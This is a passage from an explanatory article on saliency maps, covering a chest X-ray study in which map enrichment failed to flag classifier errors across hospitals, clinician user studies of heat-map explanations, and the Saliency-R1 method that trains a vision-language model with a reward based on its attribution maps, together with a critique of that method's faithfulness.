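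Other shortcuts use features that people cannot see, such as those that let networks predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) replaces visual inspection with an automated audit that uses correlations computed from the maps to locate regions linked to an attribute such as sex. These regions are only candidates, so someone still has to test whether the network relies on them.

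### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

A doctor who sees a heat map beside a diagnosis usually wants to know whether that one diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps can help doctors tell. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, counted as one decision, which made 303,768 decisions per network.

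When a network reported a finding, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site. The thresholds for reporting a finding also transferred badly between sites. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of oedema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still scored most of the Stanford cases higher than X-rays without oedema.

Grad-CAM's peaks were often in the wrong place. On 520 findings at Stanford, the peak fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% of the time for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, their point fell inside the area 88.8% of the time. As in the mammography audit, a miss may mean that the network relied on the wrong area or that the map misrepresented what the network relied on.

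To test whether a map can reveal an error when nobody has outlined the finding, Chapagai and colleagues calculated its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's total value inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers).

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the map's value, E is 1.6. A uniform map scores 1. A low E could reveal that a network relies on a marker in the corner of the X-ray. But the region includes the lungs and the heart, so a map that marks the wrong lung would still score well. For DenseNet-121, E was below 1 for fewer than 3% of the reported findings, and the medians were similar for correct and incorrect reports.

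They then measured how often a correct report had a higher enrichment than an incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance. They also built an error detector from the network's confidence, using the distance of its score from the threshold and the agreement between its outputs for the X-ray and a mirror image. They fitted this detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and applied it unchanged to the other half and to the other hospitals:

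| Network | Site | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16 | NIH | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16 | Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16 | Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The distance from the threshold alone scored between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding enrichment to confidence never improved the score by a useful amount. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site, including for findings the networks missed. The largest observed gain was 0.0076, for findings the transformer missed.

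For DenseNet-121, enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At NIH, among reports with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the fitted detector treated high enrichment as weak evidence of an error. In Hanoi, high enrichment indicated that a report was more likely to be correct. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so the reversal isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

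Much of the change probably comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. Within individual findings, enrichment predicted correctness little better than chance at both sites, with medians of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. But findings differ in how concentrated their maps are and in how often the network gets them wrong. If one hospital has more of the findings with concentrated maps and few errors, high enrichment will seem to predict correctness there, even if it predicts nothing within any single finding.

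Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's reports in Hanoi reduced the share of false reports from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Maps helped only when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labelled cases from each hospital. Enrichment then improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet-121. In these cases, a concentrated map was a sign of strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold. Refitting still did not help with false reports, and Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels to adjust the thresholds instead.

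Both networks passed the randomisation test. Replacing the final layer's weights with random ones left a correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps of 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer. A map can therefore depend on what a network has learned and still not reveal when the network is wrong. The reason is clearest for DenseNet-121, where the map's values, before clipping, add up to the class score minus its bias. When strong evidence for pneumonia leads the network to report it wrongly, the map shows where that evidence is, which is usually in the chest.

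### What happens when people use the maps

Enrichment reduces a map to one number, and a radiologist might notice something in the map that the number leaves out. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which a total of 861 clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly heat maps. Of these studies, 33 had 10 or fewer clinicians, and only eight had a low risk of bias.

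Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34. However, more trust is not a benefit if clinicians also trust the AI's mistakes, and only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect against this. Two found a benefit, both with designs made for that purpose, and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the classifications that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

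Comparing unaided clinicians with clinicians who receive both a prediction and a map does not show which of the two helped. One study in the review tested them separately. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

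*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the largest benefit from maps. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM to 99.9% with it, while reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always read the images without the maps first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images again. A bright patch over a tumour also reveals the network's answer, which may have helped the radiologists even if the map didn't work as an explanation.

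*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a test of a tool that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group of participants saw only the tool's predictions, while another also saw explanations. On a photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, the group that saw explanations improved more and was more confident. A medical expert suggested that the map had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers chose this image because the two groups differed so much on it, so it illustrates how a map can help but not how often. Maps are probably safest to use in cases like this one, where a specialist can confirm in the photograph what the map highlights.

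In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists detected more malignant lesions with an AI system's help. The system gave them estimates of cancer risk as well as maps, so the result is not evidence that the maps in particular helped.

Other studies had poorer results. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) showed physicians one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format, a box around the finding with a written report, still led to false diagnoses in 32% of cases and partly false ones in another 20%. Chapagai and colleagues report that a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not offset the harm a systematically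 biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

Clinicians may also reject a model because of its maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that the maps of a muscle-disease classifier were too broad and marked the wrong places. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Their distrust may have been justified, but a poor map can also make a sound model look bad.

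Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of the explanations they tried. One objected that the maps highlighted the most obvious anatomical boundaries rather than the areas next to them, which are the most dangerous in surgery. Another pointed out that a map doesn't show how confident the model is.

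These studies mostly measure satisfaction, trust or diagnostic accuracy. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measures whether people understand a classifier by asking them to predict its answers. Participants first studied examples of its predictions, with or without explanations. One task used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, so anyone who just identified the animal would predict its answers badly. The researchers also gave some participants uninformative explanations, to check whether any benefit came only from keeping people engaged. In one experiment, these explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers, which suggests that a wrong explanation can be worse than no explanation.

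### Rewarding a model for its maps

Researchers can also use maps in training to encourage a model to rely on the right part of an image. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way with the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL, which writes its reasoning before it answers a question. The training data include 8,080 questions about images, each with a box around the part of the image needed to answer it.

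Their map measures how much each image patch contributes directly to the scores of the words in the answer. At every layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the token the model is working on. For one word, the contribution of patch p is

sum over layers and attention heads of (attention weight on p) × (effect of p's content on the word's score).

The map also has to reflect the written reasoning, so the method replaces the direct attention weight from a patch to an answer word with a weight that passes through the reasoning. If a reasoning word gives a patch a weight of 0.2, and an answer word gives that reasoning word a weight of 0.5, this route contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The method adds up these routes, sets negative contributions to zero, and sums the maps for all the answer words. It needs no backward pass, so it is practical to run throughout training.

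The reward for an answer has three parts:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 1 if the format is correct + share of the map's value inside the box.

For each question, the model writes eight answers. Training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Two correct, properly formatted answers with 60% and 20% of their maps in the box get rewards of 2.6 and 2.2, so training favours the one with 60%.

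The table compares the larger version of the model, which has seven billion parameters, under different kinds of training. Accuracy is the average over nine sets of questions about images:

| Model | Share of map in the box | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 24.5% | 65.1% |
| Rewards for accuracy and format | 25.3% | 32.6% | 67.1% |
| Reward for the map only | – | – | 68.0% |
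| All three rewards | 30.1% | 38.6% | 68.6% |

More than half of the improvement in the maps also occurred without the map reward. But the reward clearly helped, since training on it alone produced higher accuracy than training on correct answers and format. Adding the map reward to the other two improved the score by 1.5 points, and more than half of that gain came from a single test, in which the model has to find the odd one out among similar objects.

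Better maps and better accuracy don't establish that the model relies more on the boxed region. Gong and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the image, either inside the box or outside it. The column headings in their table appear to be out of order, because as printed, stronger noise would do less damage. In the likely order, the accuracies were:

| Noise | Original model | Drop | Saliency-R1 | Drop |
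|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | 74.4% | – |
| Moderate, inside the box | 60.8% | 10.0 | 58.0% | 16.4 |
| Moderate, outside the box | 63.9% | 6.9 | 66.4% | 8.0 |
| Strong, inside the box | 50.5% | 20.3 | 48.9% | 25.5 |
| Strong, outside the box | 55.4% | 15.4 | 59.0% | 15.4 |

Noise inside the box hurt Saliency-R1 more than the original model, which suggests that training did increase its reliance on the boxed region. Gong and colleagues also conclude that background noise hurt Saliency-R1 less, but its drop was slightly larger than the original model's with moderate noise and the same with strong noise. The headings as printed would not support the conclusion either. The test also leaves out the model trained without the map reward, so it cannot show whether the change came from that reward or from the rest of the training.

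A map can improve even when the network relies on each region as much as before. Suppose the box is around A in the four-region classifier, S = min(1, A + B) + 0.5C. If a feature map splits the capped total equally between A's cell and B's, Grad-CAM gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), with a third of the map in the box. If the network instead stores the whole capped total in A's cell, Grad-CAM gives (1, 0, 0.5, 0), with two thirds in the box. Both versions give every image the same score and rely equally on B.

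Something similar could happen in a vision-language model. Its image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so a token from inside the box can carry evidence from outside it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their map, which includes only direct contributions, may not be the most faithful available. The map did well in deletion and insertion tests, but they ran those on the smaller model before this training. A map that starts out faithful may become less faithful once training rewards the model for how the map looks.

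In the Saliency-R1 user study, twelve volunteers rated the maps for 10 questions on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 3.6 for the original model to 4.5 for Saliency-R1. The volunteers found the new maps more plausible, but their ratings cannot establish whether the map reward changed what the model relies on. Testing that would require hiding the boxed region and the background in turn, with more than one replacement value, and comparing Saliency-R1 with a model trained the same way but without that reward.
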